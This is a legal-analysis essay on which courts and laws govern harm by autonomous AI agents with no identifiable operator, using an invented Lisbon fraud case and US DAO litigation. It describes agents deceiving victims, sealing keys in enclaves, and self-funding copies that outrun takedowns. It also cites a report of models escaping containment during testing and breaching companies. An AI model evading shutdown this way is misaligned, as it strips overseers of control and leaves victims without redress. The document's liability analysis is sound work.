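# Governing law for autonomous AI agents on decentralized networks with no identifiable deployer

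## Agents without an operator and the basics of choice of law

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out tasks. An operatorless agent is one that no identifiable person runs, controls or can switch off. Such an agent can trade, make offers and deceive people. When it does harm, the law is hard to apply because legislators and judges address their commands to persons. A court can order only a human being, or a body that the law treats as a person, such as a company, to pay, to stop or to hand something over.

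AI has no legal personality in English law. An AI system therefore cannot itself bear responsibility for harm, though people and businesses can, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons in its account of a statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes its reading of how English law applies to new technology. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) says that legal systems more generally attribute liability to whoever developed, deployed or operated the system, a deployer being the person or organization that puts an agent into use. This approach works only when such a party can be found. The Law Commission, the public body that reviews the law of England and Wales, has warned of "liability gaps", which Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) describes as cases where "no natural or legal person is liable" for what an AI system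 does.

When a dispute involves several countries, a court must decide whether it can hear the case and which law applies. It usually does this by linking a person, thing or event to a place, such as the town where the defendant lives or the country where the damage happened. An agent without an operator may run on strangers' machines in several countries and keep its money on a ledger with copies all over the world, so the court may have no person to locate and no obvious place to link to the dispute.

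### How software can pay for its own running

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, produced by training. Some developers publish the weights. Anyone can then download such an open-weight model and run it without an account, a contract or the developer's knowledge, and nobody can recall the copies.

To keep running, an agent needs its own funds to pay for computers. A bank account is unlikely to work because banks check who the customer is, but a blockchain wallet requires no such check. A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that a network of computers, called nodes, keep in identical copies and update together under agreed rules. The Law Commission's (2025) consultation paper on digital assets explains that Bitcoin has no master copy and that anyone can become a node by downloading the software. Moving the assets in a wallet requires its private key, a secret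 number used to sign the transfer. Qu and colleagues point out that control of the money depends on holding this key, with no verified identity behind it, and that software can hold the key as well as a person can.

Some blockchains, most notably Ethereum, also store smart contracts, which are programs that run as written when somebody calls them. An agent can use them to swap one token for another or pay for a service without human approval. Ether is Ethereum's own currency and has no issuer. A stablecoin is a token meant to hold the value of an ordinary currency, and usually a company issues it and can freeze it. USDC, issued by the American company Circle, is a dollar stablecoin.

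The key still has to be stored on some machine, whose owner could ordinarily read it. A secure enclave (also called a "trusted execution environment") is a hardware-protected part of a processor whose contents the owner cannot read or change. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that generate their keys inside the enclave and seal them there, so that nobody, including the deployer, can copy the keys out or sign in the agent's place. According to *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), the keys are safe from a compromised host only if the hardware works as intended, the code in the enclave is correct, and the attestation (the cryptographic proof of which code the enclave is running) can be trusted.

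An enclave protects secrets but cannot keep a server running. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore rejects the common claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. A wallet lets software pay without human approval, but whoever administers the servers can still shut them down. This objection is decisive for an agent on one server but loses force once the agent can rent machines elsewhere. Decentralized computing networks now sell processing time on many owners' hardware for tokens, so an agent with money can start a copy of itself on another machine before or after the first one shuts down.

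Qu and colleagues put the two conditions into symbols. Over a given period an agent funds itself if its expected revenue *R* at least covers its costs:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}}$$

Here *C*<sub>op</sub> is the total cost of running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying blockchain transaction fees, and making failed attempts. The agent survives efforts to remove it if it starts new copies faster than others take copies down, or λ<sub>spawn</sub> > λ<sub>takedown</sub>. An agent that meets only the revenue condition can be solvent and still stop running when its only server is shut down. In April 2026 Qu and colleagues judged that no agent yet met their full definition, chiefly because agents were unreliable over long stretches of paid work, but they expected such agents in the near term. Experiments like Spore.fun, whose agents hold their own wallets, partly meet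 the definition.

### Which court, which law, what effect abroad

Private international law is the rules a state's courts use when a private dispute crosses borders. Despite its name, it is domestic law. England has its own rules, while Portugal shares many of its rules with the rest of the European Union, so courts in different countries can reach different results on the same facts.

The Law Commission's *Digital assets and ETDs in private international law* (2024) uses a road accident as a recurring example, which shows the purpose of choice of law rules. Alice, a UK citizen who lives in England, is on holiday in Egypt when Bob, a US citizen who lives there, injures her while driving well over the speed limit. Alice wants compensation.

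Alice first needs to know which country's courts have jurisdiction to hear her claim. A claimant generally sues in the defendant's home court, here an Egyptian one, but most legal systems also allow a claim elsewhere if the facts have an adequate link with that country. The second question is which law applies. A court always follows its own procedure, but it may decide the substance of the case under foreign law, so an English judge could have to decide whether Bob is liable under Egyptian law. The last question is recognition and enforcement, which concerns the judgment's effect in other countries. If Bob obtains a ruling that he owes nothing, may Alice sue again in another country? If Alice wins and Bob's savings are in the United States, will an American court make him pay? Sensible claimants consider this question before they sue because, as the Law Commission remarks, there is little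 point in a judgment that nobody will enforce.

To choose the applicable law, most courts use a method that goes back to the 19th-century German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny, who held that every legal issue has a natural "seat" in one legal system. The court first sorts the issue into a category, which lawyers call characterization. It then looks up the rule for that category, which contains a connecting factor, the fact that ties the dispute to one state's law. Alice's claim is in tort, the law of civil wrongs, for which the connecting factor is generally the place where the damage occurred. The damage occurred in Egypt, so Egyptian law decides whether Bob must pay.

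A different dispute between the same two people can be governed by a different law. If they dispute who owns the car, the issue is proprietary, meaning it concerns rights in a thing that hold against everyone, and the law of the place where the car was at the relevant time governs. If Alice had hired Bob as her driver and claimed that he broke their agreement, the issue would be contractual, and the court would look first for a law the two of them had chosen. If Bob drove for a company and Alice wanted its shareholders to pay, the issue would fall under company law, and courts generally apply the law of the state where the company is registered or, in some countries, where it has its real headquarters.

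Characterization can decide who wins. In *Macmillan v Bishopsgate*, a leading English case of the 1990s that the Law Commission sets out, shares transferred in breach of trust had ended up with the defendant. Macmillan presented its claim as one of restitution, the law of giving back unjust gains, which would have made English law apply. The defendant argued that the issue was who had the better property right in the shares, which would make New York law apply. The Court of Appeal agreed with the defendant. It characterized the issue that the claim and defence together raised, rather than relying on how Macmillan had worded its claim.

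Cars and shares have some connection to a place. The Law Commission also considers things that are progressively harder to connect to one. Courts usually link a patent to the register that records it, and a debt to the debtor. A file on a single laptop is linked to the laptop's location. If five laptops hold copies, three in France, one in Germany and one in Switzerland, a court might choose France because most of the copies are there. If a cloud company has split the file among data centres around the world, the court can use the company as the connecting factor instead of the data centres, because nobody can reach the data without the company's cooperation.

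The search for the country with the closest connection fails for a wholly decentralized blockchain, because every node holds a complete copy and no node matters more than another. The law professor Matthias Lehmann coined the word "omniterritorial" for things that have equally valid connections to countries all over the world. This problem has already prompted international drafting, including the 2023 Principles on Digital Assets of UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute for private law.

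The Law Commission says that most uses of blockchains do not go this far. Many people hold their tokens through an exchange or a wallet company, and commercial ledgers tend to have an operator who decides who may join. A court can connect the dispute to that business, much as it connects a debt to the debtor or a file to the cloud company. The standard solution for a thing with no location is to find a person connected with it and use that person's location instead. When an operatorless agent deals directly on a public blockchain, there may be no such person to find. In this respect it is a harder case than an ordinary theft of bitcoin, which at least involves a human thief.

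### The separate power to regulate

Whether a state may regulate an agent is a separate question from choice of law, though the two are easy to confuse because both seem to depend on where something is. Public international law distinguishes a state's power to make rules for people and events, its power to try cases, and its power to use force against persons and property. The power to use force ends at the border, so a Portuguese bailiff cannot seize a server in Singapore. The power to make rules is less tied to territory. According to the Law Commission, states commonly extend their laws to conduct abroad that has significant effects at home, such as a price-fixing deal between foreign companies that hurts local consumers.

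The Law Commission's *Digital assets in private international law* (2025) explains that courts will apply another country's private law but never its public law, which includes criminal, tax and regulatory law. States also assert their public law unilaterally and are less concerned about overlap with other states' laws. If Bob and Alice have a road accident in Egypt, an English judge may use Egyptian law to decide whether Bob owes Alice compensation, but will not collect Bob's Egyptian speeding fine.

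A financial regulator can forbid what an agent does without determining which country's private law governs the agent's dealings, and regulators in several countries can do so at once. Someone who wants her money back needs a court that will hear her case and, under the traditional method, one law for each issue in dispute. But an operator who can't be identified is as much a problem for the regulator as for the claimant, because someone has to pay the fine.

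### The Lisbon case

The Lisbon case is invented, but each of its technical parts exists. An anonymous person releases a trading agent built on an open-weight model and keeps no key and no off switch. The agent runs in rented secure enclaves in Germany, Singapore and Texas. It persuades a woman living in Lisbon to send 200,000 USDC to a fake investment. She sends the tokens from a wallet she holds herself, so no bank or exchange handles the transfer. The agent's wallet now holds 120,000 USDC and 100 ether. It is unknown whether the agent bought any of the ether with her tokens.

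She, her lawyer and eventually a judge would have to deal with at least the following:

- Does the agent really have no operator? The releaser kept no key, but somebody may still be paying for the enclaves, updating the software or controlling a smart contract on which the agent depends.
- Does anyone else have to answer for her loss? Candidates include the releaser (if she can find out who it is), the developer that published the weights, the owners of the machines in the three locations, and Circle.
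- Can a Portuguese court hear a claim against a defendant with no name and no address, and how would she deliver the papers?
- Is this a tort, because the agent deceived her, or a contract, because she accepted an investment offer? If it is a tort, did the damage occur in Lisbon, or somewhere else that the court can attach to her wallet or to the ledger?
- Who owns the 120,000 USDC and the 100 ether, and which country's law decides? A second victim in another country might claim the same tokens.
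- What should the judge do if the connecting factors point to every country equally?
- Suppose she wins. Circle can freeze USDC, but no issuer can freeze ether, and the key is inside an enclave. Who would carry out the judgment, and in which country?
- Could a state have given the agent a home in advance, by registering it or placing it inside a company? Could its maker have built in obedience to the law before letting it go, and if so, to which state's law?

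## Testing whether an agent really has no operator

An agent may have an operator even if a claimant can't find one. Fraudsters have every reason to encourage the belief that their software runs itself, because a court that accepts it will stop looking for them. "No deployer" can also describe four different situations, and a court would have to treat each one differently.

### Four ways an operator can be missing

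Sometimes an agent has a hidden operator who holds the keys or collects the profits through an anonymous wallet. Qu and colleagues describe two ways a developer could do this with an agent that copies itself. All the copies can share one wallet that the developer set up, so the developer can cut off their funds by emptying it. Or each copy can keep its own wallet and pass part of any surplus to a second wallet shared with the developer, which they liken to taxation. They expect both arrangements to appear before agents with fully independent wallets, because both make money for the developer. A hidden operator is an ordinary defendant who has not been identified, so the claimant needs evidence more than a new rule of law. If the operator can still use the keys or drain the wallet, a court order against that person would stop the agent.

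A crowd can also control an agent. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes how people who hold an agent's token on the platform Spore.fun vote on the characteristics and purpose of its offspring. Such an agent has people with power over it, and some of them may be easy to find, but none of them can change anything alone. A court would have to decide whether they form a group that a claimant can sue, and whether that group includes someone who bought tokens but never voted.

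An agent may also have had an operator who is now gone. *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, considers the owner who dies, the owner who loses the keys, and the DAO (a group that acts through smart contracts and token votes) whose members drift away. The ledger doesn't show when this happens, because keys don't expire when their owner dies. The paper calls such agents "feralized", after domestic animals that have gone wild, and the comparison with animal law is useful. An owner answers for a domestic animal, nobody owns a wild one until somebody captures it, and many legislators punish abandonment so that owners can't shed their responsibility by letting an animal go. A departed operator did at least make a choice on some date, and a claim might attach to that choice or to a dead owner's estate. A judge would probably see more fault in throwing away the key on purpose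 than in dying unexpectedly. Winning the claim wouldn't stop the agent in either case. By then the agent may also have changed its model, code and memory, so that its conduct has little to do with what the owner set up.

It is also possible that nobody decided to deploy the software that did the harm. An agent that rents machines and copies itself can produce copies that no human knows exist. A rule that places liability on whoever put the system into use then has no obvious target. The claimant has to look instead to the people who built or released the original agent, or to those whose machines the copy runs on.

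### Who could stop the agent, layer by layer

Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, ask who can step in when something has to stop or change. This is easier to investigate than whether an agent is "autonomous", a word with at least two meanings. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* separates intelligence autonomy, a model's ability to work out its own steps, from execution autonomy, a program's ability to keep running when someone wants it to stop. Only execution autonomy matters for this test. A very simple program on a blockchain may have far more of it than a brilliant agent on one company's server, which has none.

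Hu and Rong divide the technology under an agent into six layers. The bottom layer consists of cables, data centres and wireless equipment. Telecommunications companies own most of this infrastructure and must follow national law, but they cannot pick out one agent's encrypted messages, and if they close one route, the traffic takes another. The next layer consists of the internet protocols, which move packets by address regardless of content. An internet provider could block an agent's address, but the agent could move to a new one.

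The third layer is the blockchain. A single validator, one of the thousands of nodes that approve transactions, loses money if it refuses a valid transaction, and the others process it anyway. Validators can do more by acting together. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes how Ethereum's community halted a single contract, The DAO, in 2016, but only through a bitterly contested change to the whole network.

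The next layer is the decentralized computing markets where an agent rents its machines, and the secure enclaves sit above them. Hu and Rong point out that even an enclave's manufacturer cannot access it remotely. The sixth layer is the agent itself, with its weights, memory and keys, and nobody can serve an order on it.

Hu and Rong conclude that the people in charge of each layer have a legitimate reason to disclaim what happens above them, so accountability "systematically evaporates" on the way up. This is convincing about blame but less so about stopping the agent. The owner of a rented machine can easily obey an order to switch off that machine, but not an order to stop hosting fraudulent agents, because the enclave hides which agents are fraudulent. An agent with money and a copy elsewhere will carry on after one machine is switched off, so somebody has to find all the machines and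 have them switched off at about the same time.

The six layers also leave out the services that an agent uses to reach people and markets. In an earlier field study, *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) found these services decisive, because social media platforms, domain name registrars and trading venues could each cut an agent off, however well its enclave protected it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* adds stablecoin issuers to the list and compares cutting an agent off to quarantine, since it contains the agent without ending it.

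Hu and Rong use the term "infrastructural hardness" for the degree to which the underlying technology resists intervention by any one party, or collapse. Six properties raise it:

- many nodes in many places run the agent;
- the agent alone controls its keys and other critical resources;
- the rules of the system change only by broad agreement;
- the agent has the means to survive the loss of any one provider;
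- nobody can alter the code after release;
- earlier choices limit what anyone can change later, which they call path dependency.

They offer no scale for adding these up, and an average would mislead a claimant anyway, because how easily she can stop the agent depends on its weakest layer. An agent with sealed keys, plenty of money and unchangeable contracts is still easy to stop if it runs on one rented server.

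Qu and colleagues' paper describes four levels of agent development, over which the weak points disappear. At level one, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and can shut the agent down by revoking a password. A level-two agent pays its own costs, but its host can still shut it down. A level-three agent also outpaces takedowns. A level-four agent also rewrites its own tactics and code when platforms act against it, and its developer no longer directs it.

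### Whether running everywhere means that no law applies

Hu and Rong also reuse four "invalidities", or reasons ordinary regulation is supposed to fail against decentralized agents, from an earlier article they wrote with Janna Tay. Territorial jurisdictional invalidity means agents operate on borderless networks, so no single nation's laws fully apply. Technical invalidity means the architecture resists outside control by design. Enforcement invalidity means a regulator may punish the people who launched an agent and still be unable to stop it. Accountability invalidity means an agent has no legal personality, so it cannot bear duties.

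Accountability invalidity applies to every AI system, including a chatbot on its maker's own server, so it cannot distinguish these agents from other AI systems. Technical invalidity is the same as hardness, which is a matter of degree.

The territorial claim, that "no single nation's laws fully apply", is the one most likely to mislead. It is right if it means that no nation's laws apply exclusively, but readers can easily take it to mean that an agent which runs everywhere is subject to no law. Such an agent is more likely to be subject to the laws of many places at once. The owner of a machine in Texas has to obey Texas courts, and the states where the agent's victims live can usually regulate the fraud as well, because of its effects there.

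Overlapping laws cause trouble in a private dispute because the judge has to settle on one law for each issue. But a judge can choose among laws, and a shortage of people within reach of any of them is harder to fix. Most of the apparent force of the territorial invalidity comes from the enforcement invalidity.

### Testing the best-known agents

Truth Terminal, probably the most famous of the supposedly independent agents, clearly fails the test. The researcher Andy Ayrey built it on an open-weight Llama model and let it post on the social network X. In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. A cryptocurrency called GOAT, inspired by its posts, then made its holdings worth more than a million dollars. CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* introduces Ayrey as the "human operator", and in the interview he describes choosing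 among branches of the model's output. Tech Policy Press' *The Rise and Fall and Rise Again* calls him "the agent's agent" and notes that an unidentified person created GOAT.

People controlled the money too. IQ.wiki quotes a post in which Ayrey wrote that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity. All Global News' *Truth Terminal* differs slightly, reporting that withdrawals from the wallet holding Andreessen's gift needed approval from both Ayrey and a "Truth Terminal council". ChainCatcher reports that Ayrey later announced a foundation to manage the wallet and the intellectual property. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* reports a private sale of another of Truth Terminal's tokens, on Ayrey's condition that they be "held responsibly". Anyone with a claim over Truth Terminal could therefore have contacted Ayrey, and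 later the foundation.

Spore.fun is a harder case because accounts of it conflict. Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, which rents out secure enclaves, launched it in 2024. Each agent issued its own token to pay for its computing, and reproduced if the market valued the token at $500,000. Phala advertises agents that evolve "without human intervention", and Hu and Rong write in their 2026 paper that even the original developers cannot terminate an agent or access its keys.

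Hu and Rong's own field study contradicts the part about termination. Based on interviews with core developers, they report that the developers had a "kill switch" that could end any agent at will. The developers also stepped in twice to change how new agents launched their tokens, after automated traders had bought up the supply within moments. The later paper doesn't explain the difference. Unless the system changed in the meantime, the field study is the better evidence, because it rests on interviews with people who ran the project. Both papers may still be right that the keys stayed inside the enclaves. The power to end an agent is separate from the power to spend its money, so both are worth asking about. At Spore.fun, the team that launched the agents is an obvious place for a claimant to start, because it also ran the network that hosted them. Of the original agent and its 13 recorded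 descendants, only the original was still running in May 2025, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

Freysa was a contest in which people tried to talk an agent into releasing a prize fund. As Hu and Rong describe it, the agent's decision was binding and could be changed only by persuading the agent. They take this as real independence within a narrow domain, which seems fair, but that independence covered only one decision about one pot of money. They leave open who hosted the model, who could have switched it off and whether a company stood behind it, so their account doesn't establish that Freysa had no operator.

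Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* explains how to give an agent sole control of an account on X. Generating the password inside an enclave was not enough, because a developer could reset it through a linked phone number or email address. The developers therefore linked no phone number, chose an email service that needs no recovery address, and had the enclave change the email password as well, although X could still have suspended the account. Anyone testing a claim of autonomy should look for recovery routes like these, because a developer could use any one of them to regain control.

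A newer system has a stronger cryptographic identity but is no more independent. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) describes an agent whose private key determines the weights of a small neural network, so that the Solana blockchain rejects any attempt to substitute another network. The agent ran for 2.36 days on Solana's test network and was resumed twice from the host machine. Suzuki concedes that an operator could halt or seize it. The design helps to prove which agent did something, but it cannot show that the agent has no operator.

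### Known deployers, and how rare the real thing is

The agents in the break-ins of summer 2026 had known deployers, although these cases are easy to confuse with those of operatorless agents. *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* (Stan, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped containment during testing, reached the internet and breached other organisations, and that nobody can yet say who is liable. The doubt is about fault, because no human told the models to do it. A victim could still sue the two companies running the tests and argue about fault afterwards, whereas the victim of an operatorless agent has no identifiable deployer to sue.

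None of the projects described here passes the whole test, which fits the judgement Qu and colleagues reached in April 2026. Most of the partly independent agents they examined relied on a single source of income, usually the sale of joke cryptocurrencies. They based their judgement partly on a benchmark of freelance jobs on which leading agents had completed only 2.5% of the work. Models have improved a good deal since then, so that obstacle is shrinking. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) places agents that fund themselves from blockchain revenue in one of the sparsest regions of its map of the field. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) goes further, arguing that everything today's agents do depends on a human who has the legal identity, bank account or keys. That is too sweeping if Spore.fun's keys really did stay in their enclaves, but it fits Truth Terminal well.

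Counts of registered agents don't help much, because most of these agents have somebody's address attached. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) covers the first 10,000 entries on Ethereum's main network. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that every entry is a transferable token with an owner, and that the agent's payment address is initially the owner's.

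The evidence is limited, though, because researchers study projects that advertise themselves. They could miss an anonymous agent that supports itself through fraud, since its wallet would look like any other on the ledger and its maker would be unlikely to give interviews. Operatorless agents are probably very rare today, but nobody has shown that there are none.

### A checklist, applied to the Lisbon case

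The woman in Lisbon can start on some of this without a court order because the ledger is public, but she would probably need one to get the hosts' records.

| Evidence | Signs of an operator | In the Lisbon case |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | A second signer, a recovery email address, a copy of the key outside the enclave | The releaser kept no key, but she can't assume that. Attestation identifies the code in the enclaves, which helps only if an expert can get that code and read it. |
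| Upgrade rights | Someone who can change the software, its instructions or a smart contract it depends on | Unknown. If the code has changed since release, either a person or the agent itself changed it. |
| Payment trail | The source of the agent's first money; regular payments to a wallet that supplies nothing the agent needs | She sent 200,000 USDC and 120,000 remain, so at least 80,000 went somewhere: on ether, on rent for the enclaves, or to a person. |
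| Hosting accounts | A name, a bank card or an exchange account behind the first rental or a later renewal | Hosts in Germany, Singapore and Texas may know who opened the accounts. A renewal that the agent's wallet did not pay for would point to a sponsor. |

A name in these records still has to be traced to a real person. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes a hypothetical agent that satisfies a rule requiring human owners by setting up an empty DAO and hiring people to pass the identity checks for it.

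If all four searches find nothing, the Lisbon agent's operator is both unknown and gone. Identifying whoever released the agent would then give the woman someone to sue for the release, but that person could neither stop the agent nor return her tokens. If the missing 80,000 USDC is traced to the releaser's own wallet, the releaser never really left, and the woman has an ordinary fraud case against a defendant who was hard to find.

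## Looking for a person who can be held responsible

A claimant who cannot find an operator can still look for someone else who is legally responsible for the harm. US courts have helped claimants do this with several DAOs whose founders hoped to leave nobody to sue. In each case, the courts looked to the people who held the DAO's tokens and could vote on its actions. An agent released by an unknown person may have no token holders, in which case the claimant has to consider whoever wrote or supplied the software.

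### Suing an organization through its chat box

In 2019 the company bZeroX, founded by Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, opened a platform on Ethereum where customers could use borrowed money to bet on cryptocurrency prices. In the United States such a business generally has to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, and check who its customers are. bZeroX did neither. In August 2021 it handed the platform and its administrator keys to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. Whoever held the keys could change the code, suspend trading and redirect customers' funds, and the DAO's token holders now voted on how to use the keys.

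The CFTC sued the DAO in September 2022. It settled with bZeroX at the same time, and the founders had to pay $250,000, Blockworks reports. The DAO had no address or officers, so the CFTC asked to deliver the court papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and post a notice in its online forum. Judge William Orrick agreed.

Two crypto advocacy groups and the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz objected, telling the court that a DAO is a technology and that suing it is like suing the internet. Judge Orrick rejected this in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2022), an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. He wrote that the CFTC was suing the token holders as a group for what they did with the keys. Their objection would have been stronger for software that nobody can change, such as the core contracts of the mixing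 service Tornado Cash.

Orrick then had to decide whether the group could be a defendant. Under California law, a group is an unincorporated association if it shares a common purpose, acts under a common name, and fairness requires treating it as a legal entity. He found the common purpose in governing the DAO. He seemed to include holders who never voted, because he could see no reason to own the token except to vote. He found that fairness required treating the group as an entity because the platform was breaking the registration rules and "someone must be responsible".

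The ordinary rules on delivering court papers to an association assume that it has an officer or an address. Orrick instead relied on a California provision that allows any method "reasonably calculated to give actual notice". The evidence of notice was unusually good because, soon after the CFTC used the chat box, somebody posted in the forum about the lawsuit and what to do next. When the CFTC mentioned at a hearing that Bean and Kistner held tokens, Orrick ordered it to serve them as well.

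No one appeared in court for the DAO. Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the crypto asset manager Grayscale, gave a likely reason in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*. He said that anyone who appeared would identify themselves as a member and might become personally liable. Judge Orrick entered a default judgment in June 2023, in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023). He imposed a penalty of $643,542 ($214,514 for each of three violations), banned further violations and ordered the removal of the website. According to a CFTC statement (2023), the order also applies to companies that host the site or register its domain name.

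The judgment was by default, so the judge assumed that the facts in the complaint were true, and no defendant tested the CFTC's account of who controlled the platform. The judgment is against the DAO alone and doesn't order any token holder to pay.

Part of the reasoning could make it harder for fraud victims to sue. California's definition requires a "common lawful purpose", and the objectors cited decisions that street gangs are not associations because they lack one. Orrick answered that running an exchange is lawful if you follow the rules. People who vote on the plans of an agent built to defraud could make the gang argument much more convincingly. If it succeeded, they could not be sued as a group, because their purpose was criminal. The federal definition doesn't require a lawful purpose, but only claimants enforcing federal law can use it.

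### Token holders as partners

Private victims may get more compensation from a DAO's members than from its treasury. In November 2021 a hacker tricked a developer of the same platform, then called bZx, into opening an infected document, and used the developer's keys to take about $55 million. The DAO offered a repayment plan that the victims say would take thousands of years. Nineteen of them, who together had lost $1.7 million, sued for negligence.

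The plaintiffs in *Christian Sarcuni, et al. v. bZx DAO, et al* (2023) argued that the token holders were general partners. Each general partner is liable for all of the partnership's debts, so a claimant can collect everything from the richest one. Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership "whether or not the persons intend" to. Judge Larry Burns of the US District Court for the Southern District of California found the theory plausible because token holders could vote on how to spend the treasury, and could even share it out among themselves like a dividend.

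The defendants called this a radical expansion of partnership law. Burns pointed out that the founders had chosen not to register the DAO as a company with limited liability. He also quoted Kistner, who had said on a public call that when regulators came there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community".

A second case uses a narrower version of the theory. Lido DAO pools its customers' ether, posts it as the deposit that Ethereum requires from validators, and keeps a share of the rewards. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of Lido's own tokens on an exchange in 2023 and sold them at a loss. He says Lido should have registered them as securities, and he wants Lido's large investors held liable as partners.

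In *Andrew Samuels v. Lido DAO, et al*, a company called Dolphin CL argued that Lido is software that runs without human management. Federal judge Vince Chhabria (2024) replied that, on the facts Samuels alleged, Lido is run by people who vote, keep a treasury and have hired more than 70 employees.

Burns treated everyone who held a bZx token as a partner. Samuels claims only that Lido's partners are those with enough tokens to participate meaningfully in running it, and Chhabria left the exact membership to be decided on the evidence. Defendants in both cases pointed out that if every token holder is a partner, a victim who owns a token is also liable for the wrong done to her.

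The judges decided as follows on each alleged partner.

| Defendant | Alleged connection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **bZx** | | |
| Kyle Kistner | Co-founder who took part in the DAO's decisions | Still in the case |
| Tom Bean | Co-founder who took part in the DAO's decisions | Out for now: plausibly a partner, but with too few links to California |
| bZeroX LLC | Ran the platform until August 2021 | Out: dissolved before the hack |
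| Leveragebox LLC | Ran the trading product | Out: no sign that it held tokens |
| Hashed International, AGE Crypto | Investors who took part in decisions | Still in, though both deny having held tokens |
| **Lido** | | |
| Paradigm | Bought 100 million tokens, a tenth of the total; guided development | Still in |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Bought $70 million of tokens; announced that it would take part in governance | Still in |
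| Dragonfly | Bought $25 million of tokens, then voted to sell itself more | Still in, on what Chhabria called "a closer call" |
| Robot Ventures | Joined in a purchase of 30 million tokens | Out: no sign that it took part in governance |

Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz had thus gone from arguing that nobody could sue Ooki DAO to defending themselves as possible members of another DAO.

Both rulings came at an early stage, when a judge asks only whether the claimant would have a case if the alleged facts were true. Nobody has yet had to pay because of them. DL News quotes a commentator who stresses that Chhabria's decision only lets the case proceed and sets no precedent. The rulings still suggest that a court will look for people with real power over an organization, even if it is called "autonomous". An investor who buys tokens and stays quiet is in a safer position than one who boasts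 of helping to run the organization.

### Why it was California law

All three judges applied California law, although none of these DAOs had a registered office and their members could be anywhere. One of Lido's three founders lives in Cyprus, another lives on an Australian island territory, and the third's whereabouts are unknown.

Orrick relied on a procedural rule of the American federal courts, and Chhabria later adopted his reasoning. Under that rule, the law of the state where the court sits determines whether a party that is neither an individual nor a corporation can be sued. Chhabria added that nobody in the Lido case had argued for any other law. Burns applied California's law of negligence and partnership without giving a reason.

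The federal rule determines which law decides whether a group can be sued. The judges also had to decide whether members must pay the group's debts, which the rule doesn't cover. The law governing a company usually depends on where it is registered or has its real headquarters, but a DAO may have neither. In these cases, the judges applied forum law mainly because the claimants had sued in California and the defendants didn't object.

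A Portuguese judge isn't bound by an American procedural rule and would need some other reason for choosing a law. If every court applies its own law, the same token holder could be a partner in one country and only an investor in another, and claimants would have good reason to sue wherever the law favors them. These cases are therefore better evidence that courts can find defendants than of how they should choose the governing law.

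### The people who wrote the software

When there are no voters, the developers are the next obvious people to sue. But negligence law restricts claims for purely financial loss. In the bZx case, the Southern District court explained that California generally allows such claims only where the two sides have a special relationship. The court found one, partly because the platform had been hacked before and had told users they need never worry about hackers. Its developers had also held keys that could move users' money.

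The best-known English case on developers is *Tulip Trading v van der Laan*. Tulip was a Seychelles company belonging to Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist who claimed to have invented Bitcoin. It said it had lost the private keys to bitcoin worth about $4 billion when hackers got into Wright's computer in 2020. It sued the developers who maintained the software for Bitcoin and three related networks, arguing that they owed it a duty to write an update restoring its control of the coins.

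The High Court threw the claim out in 2022, but the Court of Appeal revived it in February 2023. It thought Tulip had a realistic argument that if a small group of developers decides what goes into the code, the owners have in effect entrusted their property to that group, and the law may require the group to act in their interests. The developers said they were a shifting collection of volunteers with no such power. The court held that only a trial could establish how decentralized the networks were.

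The trial never took place. In March 2024 another judge found that Wright was not Bitcoin's inventor, and Tulip dropped its case that year. The Court of Appeal's decision therefore establishes only that such a duty is arguable.

A later court might accept the duty, but the duty depends on control, which a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. The developer has usually also promised nothing to the people an agent might harm. A claimant would do better to challenge the decision to publish, by showing that the developer released the model without precautions when it knew, or should have known, that the model was unusually good at fraud.

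*When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a California law, AB 316, that prevents anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it, and a developer several steps away from the fraud has good arguments on both points.

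### Europe's list of substitute defendants

Product liability under the EU's Directive 2024/2853 does not depend on whether the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers must pay for certain kinds of damage that defective products cause, and software, including AI systems, counts as a product. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*McCullagh on Silicon Agents*, 2026), the legal scholar Adrian McCullagh notes that poor cybersecurity can also count as a defect.

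The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. A 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products. A victim can't rely on a directive directly against a private company, so her claim depends on the legislation of the country whose law governs the case, which may not be her own.

The Directive lets victims claim from others when the manufacturer is out of reach. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU. If there is neither, she can claim from the company that stores and ships the product. If she can't identify any of these, a distributor becomes liable unless, within a month of her asking, it names one of them or its own supplier. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces. Someone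 who substantially changes a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer.

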